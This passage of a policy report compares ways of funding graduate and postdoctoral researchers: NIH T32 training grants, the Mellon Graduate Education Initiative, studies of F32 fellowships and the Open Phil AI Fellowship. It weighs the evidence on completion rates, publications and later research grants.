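| Deciding on renewals a year early | Gives the professor and student time to find other money | Reviewers have less completed work to judge |
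| A university guarantee of support | The student keeps an income if the grant ends | The university may admit fewer students or require teaching |
| A shared bridge fund | Covers short gaps at low cost | Can run out when many grants stop at once |
| Emergency fellowships for current students | A student can move to another laboratory | Changing projects may delay the degree |

A bridge fund can be cheap because only a few students need it at any one time. Suppose a university has 100 research assistants who earn $36,000 a year, and 10 of them lose their funding for four months each year. Covering their pay would cost $120,000, or $1,200 per assistant, before tuition. If an agency-wide delay stopped the pay of 50 students for the same four months, the cost would rise to $600,000. Bridge funds therefore protect students much better when one professor's grant is interrupted than when many grants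 are delayed at once, as in 2026.

Paying in advance protects students better in such a year, but it leaves less money for other applicants. In the 2025 fiscal year, NIH committed an estimated $2.1 billion to new and renewed research grants that it funded in full from the start, compared with $964 million in 2024. AAMC estimates that these made up 25% of competitive research grants, up from 10%. Paying up front left money for fewer awards, as it did with the GRFP in 2025.

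A promise of several years' funding is less secure than money the university already holds, since NIH was able to terminate grants before professors had spent them. A private funder can avoid this risk by transferring the full amount at the start. It should also reserve part of the grant for the student's pay, because a professor who is short of money may otherwise spend it on equipment or other staff.

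## Training grants to departments: the NIH and Mellon programs

Training grants reduce students' dependence on any one professor's grant and give the funder a say in how programs train them. NIH has used such grants in biomedicine for decades, and the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation tried a version in the humanities. NIH's trainees have had successful careers, but much of their advantage may come from how NIH chose programs and how programs chose students. The Mellon grants had modest effects on how many students finished and how long they took.

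### How a T32 grant works

A T32 program may cover one department or several. Under NIH's current rules, the university's application has to describe the planned training and the professors who could supervise trainees, and justify the number of places requested. It also has to report how many earlier students finished, how long they took, what they published and what jobs they found. The university must explain how it will ensure that trainees can continue if their supervisor temporarily loses research funding.

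Outside scientists then score the training plan, the program's directors, the supervisors, the pool of possible trainees and the program's record. They don't review any student's research idea. A program that applies in January can receive money in December at the earliest. A grant lasts up to five years, and the program can apply to renew it.

The program director appoints students, usually for 12 months at a time. NIH tells directors to choose people who plan to stay in the program for at least two years, though the training grant need not pay for all of that time. It covers a stipend, a contribution to tuition, conference travel and some of the costs of training. For overheads, NIH adds only 8% of most direct costs, instead of the rate that each university negotiates for research grants. The university may therefore have to spend some of its own money to run the program well. (UK centers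 for doctoral training, including one in AI safety, also give the money to a university program that picks the students.)

Most trainees also need other funding. *The Early Career Progress of NRSA Predoctoral Trainees and Fellows* (Pion, 2001), which NIH's working group cited, evaluated 1981–1992 graduates. The National Research Service Award (NRSA) is the NIH program that includes T32s and individual fellowships. Biomedical trainees and fellows had a median of three years of NRSA support, usually starting in the first three years of the doctorate. Only about 10% had no other source of funding, according to the chapter *The NRSA Study and Comparison Groups*. A student might spend the second and third years on a T32 and then become a research assistant on the supervisor's grant, without changing laboratory or project.

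### What organized training adds

NIH requires programs to use training grants for more than stipends. Trainees take courses in experimental design, data analysis and research ethics, and learn to present their work and apply for their own funding. The program must also tell them about careers outside universities and offer some direct experience, such as internships or job shadowing.

Supervisors must take training in mentoring, and the program must check how well each student and supervisor are working together. It also needs a plan for removing supervisors who continue to mentor badly. This gives the program more power over supervision than it would have if professors hired their own assistants. But a professor removed from the program can still use a research grant to take on students.

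These requirements cover what a program offers, and students' experiences can differ a lot. National data record who held a traineeship and for how long, but not how much mentoring or teaching each person received, so studies of trainees' careers can't show which parts of the training helped.

### The careers of NIH trainees

Pion's evaluation covered about 12,000 biomedical scientists who had held a traineeship or fellowship for at least nine months. About 95% had held only traineeships, so the results mostly describe training grants. Pion compared these scientists with two groups who earned doctorates in the same fields and years. One group had graduated from the same departments without this support, and the other came from departments that had no NIH training grants.

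The figures below come from the evaluation's final chapter, *Summary and Conclusions*. The last column shows whether the award still helped predict the outcome after Pion adjusted for other differences, such as field and university reputation.

| Outcome, biomedical sciences | Trainees and fellows | Others from the same departments | Departments without training grants | Did the award still matter after adjustment? |
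|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average years to the PhD | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 | Yes, slightly |
| Took a postdoctoral position | 77.9% | 59.9% | 47.6% | Yes, slightly |
| In a research career in 1995 | 87.2% | 77.2% | 72.3% | Not noticeably |
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 39.3% | 29.1% | 32.0% | Not noticeably |
| Applied for an NIH or NSF grant | 46.3% | 35.0% | 26.3% | No |
| Won a grant, among applicants | 66.8% | 55.0% | 47.0% | Only compared with the same departments |
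| Average articles since the PhD | 12.8 | 9.7 | 8.9 | No |

Multiplying the two rows on grants gives the share of all graduates who had won at least one. That share was about 31% for trainees and fellows, 19% for others from the same departments and 12% for people from elsewhere. These differences are large for a program meant to produce researchers.

The adjustments greatly shrink most of the differences, but they may also remove some real effects. For several outcomes, Pion adjusted for whether people had taken a postdoctoral position or become professors. A traineeship might help someone get a good postdoctoral position, which then leads to a faculty job and a grant. Adjusting for these steps would hide the traineeship's contribution, a problem Pion recognizes. A "no" in the last column is therefore not good evidence that traineeships had no effect.

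The most convincing difference is in postdoctoral training. According to *Early Career Outcomes of NRSA Predoctoral Training in the Biomedical Sciences*, in fields where nearly everyone takes a postdoctoral position, trainees and fellows were about 5 percentage points more likely than similar graduates to take one. In other fields, the adjusted difference was 10 to 12 points. They don't seem to have taken these positions for lack of alternatives. About 6% said they had accepted one because there were no suitable jobs, compared with 8% of others from the same departments and 13% of people from departments without training grants.

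Pion's comparisons include only people who earned the doctorate. An estimated 76% of trainees and fellows finished, but the evaluation gives no comparable figure for the other two groups. It therefore can't show whether traineeships keep students from dropping out.

The evaluation also found that, after adjustment, trainees first appointed in their first three years took an average of 6.3 years to finish, compared with 7.1 years for those appointed later. This has encouraged the view that programs should give traineeships to new students, and Pion suggests that early support lets students concentrate on their courses. But there would be a gap even if the timing of the money made no difference. A student who finishes in five years cannot be first appointed in the sixth, so the later group includes more students who were already taking a long time. Programs may also offer the early places to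 the new students they consider most promising.

### How selection could explain the advantage

NIH gives training grants to programs that reviewers rate highly, so trainees are concentrated at strong universities. Pion found that 82% of biomedical trainees and fellows had earned their doctorates at universities ranked in the top quarter for the biomedical sciences, compared with 16% of people from departments without training grants.

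The figure was 63% for people from the same departments as the trainees. This comparison doesn't fully remove the advantage of attending a better department. A leading department might have most of its students on traineeships and a weaker one only a few, so when Pion pooled all the departments, a larger share of the trainees than of the comparison group came from the leading ones.

Suppose graduates of top-ranked universities are 15 percentage points more likely than others to have research careers, however they paid for the doctorate. The difference in the share who graduated from those universities, 82% against 16%, would then account for roughly 10 of the 15 points separating trainees from people at departments without training grants. The smaller difference within trainees' own departments, 82% against 63%, would account for only about 3 of the 10 points separating them from others there.

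How programs chose students could explain much of the rest. Some training directors told NIH that they picked the best students available, while others also considered who had alternative funding. Among the biomedical trainees and fellows, 26% had attended highly selective colleges as undergraduates, compared with 13% of other graduates from the same departments. Pion had no measure of research ability from before the award. A director who reads recommendation letters and talks to students can see ability and ambition that a national database doesn't record.

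The behavioral sciences offer a partial check because trainees and their classmates had more similar backgrounds. About 69% of trainees and 72% of classmates had attended top-ranked universities, and 19% and 16% had come from selective colleges. In 1995, 57% of the trainees and fellows and 54% of their classmates had research-related jobs, a gap of 3 points compared with 10 in biomedicine. The gap in tenured and tenure-track jobs was almost as large as in biomedicine, at 8 points, but it was not statistically significant. Behavioral scientists had also held the awards for a shorter time, a median of two years, so any real effect might have been weaker.

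Selection could equally explain a more recent result for postdoctoral researchers. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* (Mueller, Schnirel and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 people who had trained on T32 grants at Stanford with 2,021 other former Stanford postdocs in health-related fields. Everyone in the study was a US citizen or permanent resident. About 40% of the postdocs became faculty members, with no significant difference between the groups, but the former T32 trainees were significantly more likely to have faculty jobs that consisted mainly of research.

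Studying one university removes differences in prestige between universities, but Mueller and colleagues did not adjust for field, earlier publications or whether someone had a medical degree. By their account, T32 programs prepare people who are already committed to a research career, and this commitment could lead to a research job even without the program. The comparison group also includes an estimated 54 to 108 people who had held T32 places but whose places the researchers could not confirm, which would make the groups look slightly more alike than they were.

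The difference seemed larger among postdocs from underrepresented minorities. About 31% of the T32 trainees in this group got research faculty jobs, compared with 17% of the other postdocs in it. But the 31% was only 10 of 32 people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are also weak evidence about doctoral students, because everyone in the study already had a doctorate or medical degree. A program that helps a trained scientist or physician apply for faculty jobs may do less for a new graduate student.

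### The Mellon initiative in the humanities

The Mellon Foundation's Graduate Education Initiative is a better test of what happens when a funder pays departments to change. It began in 1991 in response to high dropout rates and long doctorates in the humanities and related social sciences. Over ten years, the foundation spent almost $85 million on 54 departments at ten leading US universities, according to Ehrenberg, Zuckerman and colleagues in *Educating Scholars* (2010). That averages about $160,000 a year per department.

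The Mellon Foundation had concluded that giving students more money would not be enough if departments kept the same requirements and supervision. It asked departments to review their courses and examinations, improve advising and set clearer timetables. Much of the money went to students, and departments could use it to reward progress, for example by giving final-year fellowships to students who had met earlier deadlines. Departments also paid for summer research and ran workshops on writing a dissertation proposal.

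Groen, Jakubson and colleagues (2008) evaluated the initiative in *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education*. They used records of students who entered before and after it began, in funded departments and in comparison departments that got no Mellon money. They estimated how the initiative changed students' chances of graduating, dropping out or continuing in each year of study. Because they looked at changes over time, they would not credit the grant for results that came from a department always having had good students.

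They found that the initiative reduced dropout, shortened the time to the degree and raised the share of students who finished, all modestly. The true effects may be somewhat larger if the comparison departments copied the reforms or improved their own funding to compete for students. They could be smaller, since universities may have nominated departments that were already prepared to change.

The gains seem to have come partly from better financial support, but also from smaller entering classes and stronger students. Smaller classes can raise the completion rate without producing more doctorates. If a department that used to admit 20 students and graduate 10 now admits 15 and graduates 9, its completion rate rises from 50% to 60%, but it produces one fewer doctorate. This may still be an improvement, because six students leave without a degree instead of ten. If some of the gain comes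 from attracting stronger students, those students might have finished at another university anyway.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also used a survey of former students to study changes within departments. Whether students finished depended on the quality of advising, the clarity of the department's requirements and expectations, and the timing and amount of financial support. These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much changing only one would help. For example, a department with clear deadlines may also have professors who take more interest in their students.

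Training grants to departments might affect laboratory science differently from the humanities. Humanities students usually work alone, often on topics far from their supervisor's research, and may go months without discussing a draft, so a deadline or a regular seminar could make a large difference to them. A biomedical student is more likely to see colleagues and a supervisor every day and to work on a project with its own deadlines. Most humanities students also have no research assistantship to fall back on, so money that frees them from teaching gives them more time for the dissertation.

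The causes of delay can also differ between fields. A professor who runs a laboratory may want to keep an experienced student for another year of experiments, and to prevent that, a program would have to limit the professor's power. In the humanities, the supervisor usually gains little from a delay, but a student may put off graduating because there are few academic jobs. The Mellon results are good evidence that departments can improve completion when a funder pays them to reorganize a program, but these differences make them much weaker evidence of how large the improvement would be in biology or computer science.

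### Kaushik's proposal to separate mentoring from research grants

Kaushik (2022), in *Improving Graduate-Student Mentorship by Investing in Traineeship Grants*, argues that the main problem with research assistantships is that one professor controls both a student's pay and training. This can lead to unreasonable work demands and make it hard to leave a bad supervisor. The proposal, which the Institute for Progress published with the Federation of American Scientists' Day One Project, recommends that every large federal science agency set up traineeships modeled on NIH's. It would also increase NIH's training budget.

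Three other recommendations concern mentoring. Each student on a federal research grant would have an individual development plan, a written plan for training and career goals. Universities with training grants would have to train professors in mentoring and consider their mentoring in promotion and tenure decisions. Agencies would fund networks through which professors could learn better mentoring methods.

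Kaushik complains that NIH let its training grants grow more slowly than the rest of its budget. This fits the broader figures in *Trends in NIH-supported career development funding* (Conte, Schnell and colleagues, 2020), which show that training grants, fellowships and career development awards together fell from 4.72% of the NIH budget in 2010 to 4.33% in 2018.

The case for expansion is weaker in its claim that training grants have worked. Kaushik calls them a proven way to strengthen mentoring, but relies mainly on career statistics that match those in Pion's evaluation. That evaluation did not measure mentoring and could not establish that the awards caused the better careers. Kaushik also exaggerates one advantage by writing that about 37% of NIH-supported graduates held faculty positions seven to eight years after the doctorate, compared with 16% of graduates from institutions without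 NIH training grants. In Pion's evaluation, those percentages are for positions at top-ranked institutions only. For tenured and tenure-track jobs at any university, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Even if the grants improved trainees' careers, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari's results suggest that moving students from assistantships to traineeships might not produce more researchers. Trainees still depend on a supervisor for laboratory space, materials and recommendation letters, and often for a research assistantship when the traineeship ends. Kaushik's development plans for students on research grants wouldn't require changing who pays the students, and would also reach foreign students, who can't hold NIH traineeships.

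There is still a good argument for paying trainees through the program. A program that controls the money can help a trainee move to another laboratory without first asking the new supervisor to find a salary, and it can stop sending trainees to a professor who treats them badly. Rules attached to a research grant don't give the program these powers, because the professor still controls the money. It is unclear whether programs use them.

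NIH could run a stronger test, because it scores every T32 application that reviewers discuss and funds only some of them. It could compare programs just above the funding line with programs just below it, and follow all their students, including those who never hold a traineeship. The comparison would reduce bias from department selection. Following all the students would avoid bias from directors choosing the best ones, and would capture any benefit that a training grant has for the whole department. Programs that narrowly miss can apply again, so some of the comparison group would soon have grants too, but their later start would still be informative.

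### Training grants in 2025 and 2026

NIH has not expanded traineeships as Kaushik proposed. It made fewer training and career development awards in 2025 and 2026, but AAMC counts T32 training grants in the same category as awards to individual researchers, so the fall doesn't show how many doctoral traineeships disappeared.

NIH still accepts new applications for T32 grants, but it has changed the recruitment requirements. Programs used to submit a plan for recruiting a more diverse group of trainees. In March 2025, NIH revised the rules to match its new priorities. It now asks programs to consider applicants from a range of educational backgrounds and prohibits them from using race, ethnicity or sex to decide who is eligible or whom to select.

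NIH has also moved the review of training applications to its central review office and created standing panels to review them, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies. The agency has changed its requirements for mentor training and for data on past trainees, partly to reduce paperwork.

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that supported about 61% of the basic biomedical scientists in Pion's study, is making the largest change to doctoral traineeships. For applications due on or after January 25, 2027, it will replace its 12 areas of doctoral training with 8 broader ones. A university can hold only one grant in each area. One of the eight areas is for universities that have no other NIGMS grant of this kind, so a university with several grants can hold at most seven.

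This could push some large universities to merge their programs, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of trainees, since a merged program can request more places. NIGMS expects current grants to continue to the end of their project periods and says it intends to maintain "well-justified institutional support" while spreading training across more institutions and regions. If NIGMS moves places to universities that have fewer, researchers could also learn more from a later evaluation about what the training adds, because a smaller share of trainees would come from the highest-ranked universities.

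## NIH postdoctoral fellowships and applicants near the cutoff

Researchers who study doctoral funding usually have to guess how reviewers judged the people they compare. NIH's records on postdoctoral fellowships include reviewers' scores for both winners and applicants who narrowly missed, so researchers can compare applicants whom reviewers thought about equally good. These applicants already had doctorates, which limits what the results can show about students. But the results are some of the best evidence on what a fellowship does for young scientists who have other ways of getting paid.

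The F32 is an NIH fellowship that supports individual postdoctoral researchers for up to three years. Applicants propose a research project and find a senior scientist to mentor them. In 2008, 1,487 of the 16,370 people on National Research Service Awards were F32 fellows, according to NBER Digest's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018).

The best-known study of these fellowships is Jacob and Lefgren (2011), *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*. The "training grants" in the title are F32s, and the study did not cover T32s.

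### About one extra article in five years

Jacob and Lefgren explain the method in detail in an earlier paper that also covers research grants, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2007). They began with all F32 applications from 1980 to 2000. Reviewers scored each application, with lower scores being better, and each NIH institute funded applications roughly in order of score until its money ran out. The cutoff therefore varied between institutes and years, and applicants could not know it in advance. Jacob and Lefgren measured how far each score was from the cutoff for its institute and year, which let them combine the data from all institutes and years.

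The researchers had to find applicants' publications by surname and initial, which doesn't work well for common names, so they kept only applicants with unusual surnames, who had submitted 44% of the applications. After they dropped a few small groups, 13,462 applications remained.

Institutes did not follow the scores exactly, and some winners turned the fellowship down to take a job, so making the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of receiving a fellowship by only 34 percentage points. Jacob and Lefgren therefore used the cutoff as an instrumental variable. A group of 100 applicants who just made the cutoff would include 34 more fellows than a group of 100 who just missed it. The study's results imply that the first group would also publish about 29 more articles over five years. If the additional fellowships account for all of those articles, each fellowship adds about 0.86 articles.

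Unsuccessful applicants published an average of 4.56 articles in that time, so the gain is about 19%, which Jacob and Lefgren round to one article and 20%. An ordinary regression that adjusted for score, background and earlier publications gave a gain of 0.67 articles, or 15%, which is not significantly different from the first estimate. Applicants on the two sides of the cutoff did not appear to differ before they applied, which makes it more believable that the fellowship caused the gain.

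The gain seems to have lasted. In years six to ten, fellows published an estimated 1.2 more articles (the average was 5.8), although the evidence for this was weaker. They also received about 23 more citations (the average was 200), but that difference could be due to chance.

Some of the extra articles came from people who might otherwise have done little research. Relative to the usual rate, the fellowship raised the chance of publishing anything by about 11% and the chance of publishing at least five articles by 23%. These estimates depend on the assumption that scores and background account for the differences between winners and losers. When Jacob and Lefgren used the cutoff instead, the estimates were similar but less precise.

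A fellowship may also change what people work on. Fellows published more in the journals favored by other researchers funded by the same institute. The estimated increase was 9% in the ordinary regression and about 7% in the cutoff comparison, though the cutoff estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. So a funder may influence a fellow's topics even when the fellow writes the proposal.

### Where unsuccessful applicants found money

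People who don't get an F32 rarely go without pay. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual alternatives, which include a job on the mentor's research grant, a place on a T32, foundation money and reapplying. Some leave academic research. While NIH's budget was doubling, new F32 applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002, probably because research grants were paying for more postdoctoral jobs. Many young scientists seem to have seen these jobs as a good substitute for a fellowship.

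The estimate of 0.86 articles therefore compares a fellowship with the next-best option. Jacob and Lefgren examined displacement more closely for R01 research grants, using 54,742 applications from 18,135 researchers. The grants averaged $1.7 million, and winning one added 1.18 articles over five years in the ordinary regression and 0.85 in the cutoff comparison. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 articles in the same period, and Jacob and Lefgren put the increase at 7%. The cutoff estimate is not statistically significant, but its margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 2.8 articles.

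The F32 and the R01 lead to almost the same gain in articles, although the percentage gain is about three times as large for the F32. A two-year F32 cost about $120,000 in 2018, or roughly $140,000 per additional article, compared with $1.4 million to $2 million for an R01. These figures don't show that fellowships produce science at a tenth of the cost. An unsuccessful R01 applicant may publish almost as much only because another funder has paid for the work, and that money then isn't available for other people's research.

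Jacob and Lefgren offer two explanations for the small effect of R01s. Additional money may do little for researchers near the cutoff, or applicants who are turned down may find other funding. In the paper's model of displacement, many funders want to support the researchers who would make the best use of an additional dollar, and they agree on who those researchers are. If NIH turns down one of these researchers, another funder supports that person instead, so NIH's decision makes little difference to their work. Displacement is weaker if NIH values a topic that other funders don't, or notices a promising researcher they have missed.

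To look for displacement directly, they first checked NSF funding. R01 winners received about $22,000 less from NSF over five years, or about 1% of the value of an average R01. They then took a random sample of about 500 researchers and read the acknowledgments in two of each person's articles, published three to five years after the application. Of the articles they could find, 83% listed some funding. Articles by unsuccessful applicants were less likely to list NIH funding but no less likely to list at least one source, and the total number of sources did not differ significantly. Co-authors' grants and smaller funders seem to have supported researchers who did not win an R01.

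This is useful evidence of displacement, but it comes from the acknowledgments in articles, so it misses experiments that researchers abandoned for lack of money. Jacob and Lefgren accept that losing a grant probably stops some less promising projects.

The R01 estimates have other weaknesses. About 24% of applications that missed the cutoff won the grant after the researcher revised and resubmitted them, so the results mostly describe people who never succeeded or didn't try again. Researchers who won because they just made the cutoff had also published 5.5 fewer articles in the previous ten years than those who just missed it. The cutoff estimate is therefore probably too low, while the ordinary regression estimate is probably too high. Since the two estimates differ by only a third of an article, it seems safe to conclude that the effect is small.

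Displacement may be weaker for F32s, because a new PhD has fewer grants and established collaborators to fall back on. Jacob and Lefgren didn't check how unsuccessful F32 applicants supported themselves, so this is a guess.

These estimates also can't show what would happen if NIH abolished the program. Former applicants would then compete with everyone else for jobs on research grants, and some would probably leave science. For this reason, Jacob and Lefgren think the total effect of F32s is much larger than their estimate. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, however, compared biomedical postdocs before and after the government decided in 1997 on a large increase in NIH funding, and found that their individual output changed little and they spent longer in postdoctoral positions. Total output could still have grown, since there may have been more postdocs.

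### The chance of winning a research grant later

An extra article matters little if the fellow then leaves research, so Heggeness and colleagues looked at whether fellows later won NIH research grants, particularly R01s, which usually mark when a biomedical scientist becomes independent. They used NIH records on F32 applicants from 1996 to 2008 and followed them until 2015, counting only grants won at least four years after the application. They excluded applications to small institutes and those with the worst scores, almost none of which NIH had funded, leaving 9,276 fellows and 5,000 unsuccessful applicants.

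About 20.4% of the fellows later won an R01, compared with 12.2% of the others. Heggeness and colleagues matched fellows with similar unsuccessful applicants to remove the effect of selection. In 2018 they estimated that the fellowship raised the chance of winning any NIH research grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. Their 2023 follow-up, *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, gave lower estimates of 4.0 to 6.3 points for any NIH research grant and 2.6 to 4.6 points for an R01.

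The follow-up studied the same applicants, so its lower estimates do not mean that the fellowship had become less effective. The higher estimates in 2018 came from a matching method that left out the review score, because the method failed when the score was included. The follow-up's preferred estimates came from a method that could use the score. It also reported results for a smaller sample of 8,630 people, chosen so that fellows and others were evenly matched by institute and year.

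| What the researchers matched on | Any NIH research grant, main sample | R01, main sample | Any NIH research grant, smaller sample | R01, smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score only | +4.0 | +2.6 | +1.5 (not significant) | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Score, institute and funding round | +4.4 | +3.4 | +3.9 | +3.2 |
| The same, with an exact match on institute | +4.1 | +3.1 | +3.9 | +3.3 |
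| Score, round and personal characteristics, with an exact match on institute | +6.3 | +4.6 | +6.3 | +5.1 |

The figures are in percentage points. The estimates get larger when the researchers also match on personal characteristics such as age and degree. This may be because matching people on many characteristics at once means accepting larger differences in their scores. If so, part of the gain in the last row is due to the fellows' better scores rather than the fellowship. For the increase in the chance of winning an R01, about 3 points seems a more cautious estimate than 4.6.

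Even a gain of 3 percentage points would be a quarter of the rate at which unsuccessful applicants win R01s. It would mean about three more R01 winners for every 100 fellowships. At $120,000 each, 100 fellowships cost $12 million, or around $4 million per additional R01 winner. As with the GRFP, that overstates the cost if the fellowship frees a mentor's grant to pay somebody else.

Much of the difference arises because fellows are more likely to apply for grants. About 42% of them later applied for an NIH research grant, compared with 29% of those turned down for the fellowship. Among those who applied, 63% of the fellows and 57% of the others won at least one. The fellowship may encourage people to stay in academic research more than it makes them better at winning grants. Some of the gap may also come from rejection discouraging people rather than from the award helping them.

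Jacob and Lefgren's results on later funding are less encouraging. After accounting for the original score, they found no increase in the amount of NIH money that fellows received in years six to ten, although fellows were more likely to receive some. The amounts vary so much between researchers that a small increase in the number of grant winners could easily fail to show up in the average.

Both studies of later grants also miss successful careers that don't involve NIH. A scientist who runs a company's laboratory or works abroad looks the same in these records as one who has left research.

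### When NIH doesn't follow the scores

In a 2020 paper, *Administrative discretion in scientific funding*, Ginther and Heggeness argued that regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cutoff, does not work here because NIH staff depart from the scores too often. The 2023 follow-up repeats the argument. Across all funding rounds, 12.3% of F32 applications received a decision out of line with their score, and the share ranged from about 7% to 21% in individual rounds.

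Heggeness, Ginther and their co-authors interviewed program officers at four institutes to find out why. Staff read the whole application, including the reviewers' comments. They consider the quality of the proposed training site and whether the project fits the institute's priorities. Program officers then argue for the applications they prefer, and the director or a deputy makes the final decision. If staff choose freely among good applications, there may be no real cutoff to study.

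Critics are right that scores alone don't decide who gets a fellowship, but Jacob and Lefgren knew this and used a method that allows for it, so their estimate still has value. Suppose staff pass over an applicant just inside the cutoff and fund a more promising one just outside it. Comparing fellows with everyone else would then be biased, because staff picked the stronger applicant. Jacob and Lefgren instead compare everyone inside the cutoff with everyone outside it, funded or not, so the staff's choice doesn't change which group either applicant is in. The method works as long as making the cutoff greatly raises the chance of a fellowship, and here it does, by 34 percentage points.

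Discretion in awarding fellowships makes the results less precise and more dependent on assumptions. When the chance of an award changes less sharply at the cutoff, researchers have to include applicants further from it and assume how publications would vary with scores if there were no fellowships.

Jacob and Lefgren also used one cutoff for each institute and year, although NIH makes decisions in three rounds a year. If an institute funded scores up to 170 in one round and 190 in another, a yearly cutoff of 180 would misclassify some applicants. The results held up across several ranges of scores and several assumptions about the shape of the relationship between scores and later outcomes, but the more flexible versions were much less precise. The estimate of 0.86 articles is therefore best read as a modest positive effect of uncertain size.

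Matching doesn't solve the problem of staff discretion, and may handle it worse. If two people had the same score at the same institute in the same round and only one won, something other than the score decided the award. Heggeness and colleagues argue that staff can't have chosen on qualities missing from the data, because the institute couldn't see those qualities either. But according to their own interviews, staff read applications and judge training environments, and the data contain neither the proposals nor the reviewers' comments. If staff are good at spotting future grant winners, matching overstates the fellowship's effect, because the people they chose would have done better anyway. The bias would be smaller if staff mostly chose projects that suited the institute's priorities, which may have little to do with an applicant's ability.

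NIH has since made cutoffs even less useful for research. Around half of its institutes used to set paylines, or score cutoffs for funding, though they made exceptions. NIH (2025) told institutes to stop relying on them from January 2026. *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that several directors expected little change because they already looked beyond scores. Researchers comparing training grants just above and below the funding line would still do better to use applications from before 2026.

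Another proposal could create a new cutoff. *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) describes an NIH plan to stop showing numerical scores to applicants and NIH staff. They would see only whether an application was "Most Competitive" (the top 25%), "Competitive" (the next 25%) or not discussed. NIH took comments until October 13 (*Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). If NIH adopts the plan, two applications with nearly identical scores could fall on either side of the 25% line and look quite different to the staff who choose between them. Researchers could compare such applications if NIH kept the scores and gave them access.

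### Lessons for doctoral students

Displacement probably matters at least as much for doctoral students as for postdocs, since most students who don't win a fellowship can rely on an assistantship. Jacob and Lefgren's model suggests that a fellowship will do more for students other funders would overlook, or for work other funders don't want to support, than for students every department is trying to recruit.

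The F32 results also make the modest gains found for GRFP fellows more credible. The two national fellowships support different career stages and were studied with different methods, but both seem to raise publications somewhat without greatly changing the average career. A funder that expects much larger effects from a doctoral fellowship would need a specific reason, such as a lack of other money in its field.

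Everyone in the F32 studies had already finished a doctorate, so the studies can't show how funding affects completion, where the GRFP's benefit is clearest. They are also poor evidence on whether new students should choose their own topics, because F32 applicants have spent years learning what makes a project workable and have a mentor's support for a particular proposal. F32 applicants mostly have basic research skills already, so the studies can't show how students should learn them.

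A doctoral fellowship may also prevent fewer departures from research than an F32 does. A scientist who fails to win an F32 can immediately take a well-paid job that requires a PhD. A doctoral student who fails to win a fellowship would have to give up the degree to leave, and so has more reason to carry on with other funding.

Researchers could test some of this with the F31, NIH's fellowship for individual doctoral students, since reviewers score those applications too. They could follow F31 applicants from before 2026 and record whether they finished the doctorate, how they paid for the rest of it and what they worked on. But students usually apply after they have joined a laboratory and planned a project, so even this study would miss those who drop out early.

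## How AI safety funders have paid for doctorates

Funders of AI safety research began much as NSF did, by picking promising doctoral students and paying them directly. The best-known fellowship has had no new class since 2022, and another took no applications in fall 2026. Research grants to professors can also pay doctoral students, but often for two years or less. Several former fellows have had impressive careers, but most of the fellows were already studying at leading universities when they won their fellowships. No funder seems to have published an evaluation.

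### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, chose 41 fellows for its AI Fellowship between 2018 and 2022. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), each fellow received $40,000 a year for living costs, $10,000 a year for research expenses, and tuition and fees through the fifth year of the doctorate. Students at universities in the United States, Canada and Europe could hold the award.

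| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total awarded | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.245 million | $178,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.325 million | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million | $230,000 |
| 2021 | More than 397 | 5 | $1.3 million | $260,000 |
| 2022 | – | 11 | $1.84 million | $167,000 |

The averages vary partly because fellows joined at different stages. Adam Gleave, for example, was already in the fifth year of his doctorate when he joined the 2022 class. The 2022 average is also low because another funder, the Future of Life Institute, provided half the funding for five fellows, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022).

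The 2021 figures come from *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists four fellows and $1 million in total but still names five people, so one of them may have given up the award.

About one in 80 applicants won an Open Philanthropy fellowship in 2021, compared with nearly one in five for the GRFP in 2026. Open Philanthropy wanted people with excellent academic records, technical knowledge and careful reasoning who were interested in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research, but they did not already have to be working on safety.

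Fellows could work on any topic within AI. Open Philanthropy suggested three areas as examples: teaching AI systems goals that are too complex to write down, making systems behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, and understanding how models work internally. It expected fellows to find other promising directions themselves.

The early fellows worked on a wide range of subjects. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow, had built the first AI system to beat top players at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez, in the class Open Philanthropy announced in 2019, was looking for ways to build much larger neural networks, which could make AI more powerful without making it safer. None of the seven biographies from 2018 mentions alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but seven of the eleven from 2022 do. Open Philanthropy may have started to favor such applicants, or more of them may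 have applied.

### What the fellowship could have changed

Of the 41 fellows, 35 had already started a doctorate when Open Philanthropy announced their awards, and the other six were about to start one, so the fellowship probably caused few people to begin a doctorate. It could still have kept some from leaving for industry, as the GRFP may have done in computer science.

Most fellows could also have been funded easily in other ways. Twelve were at Berkeley and eleven at Stanford, whose computer science departments are among the best in the world. In the last call for applications, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) welcomed applications from students who already had funding if the program's mission and community appealed to them. For those students, the award may have done little more than replace other funding, as Jacob and Lefgren's model would predict.

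The fellowship may have had more effect on what students worked on, by letting them switch to a safety problem without finding new money. Finding out how often this happened would require comparing fellows' topics with those of similar students.

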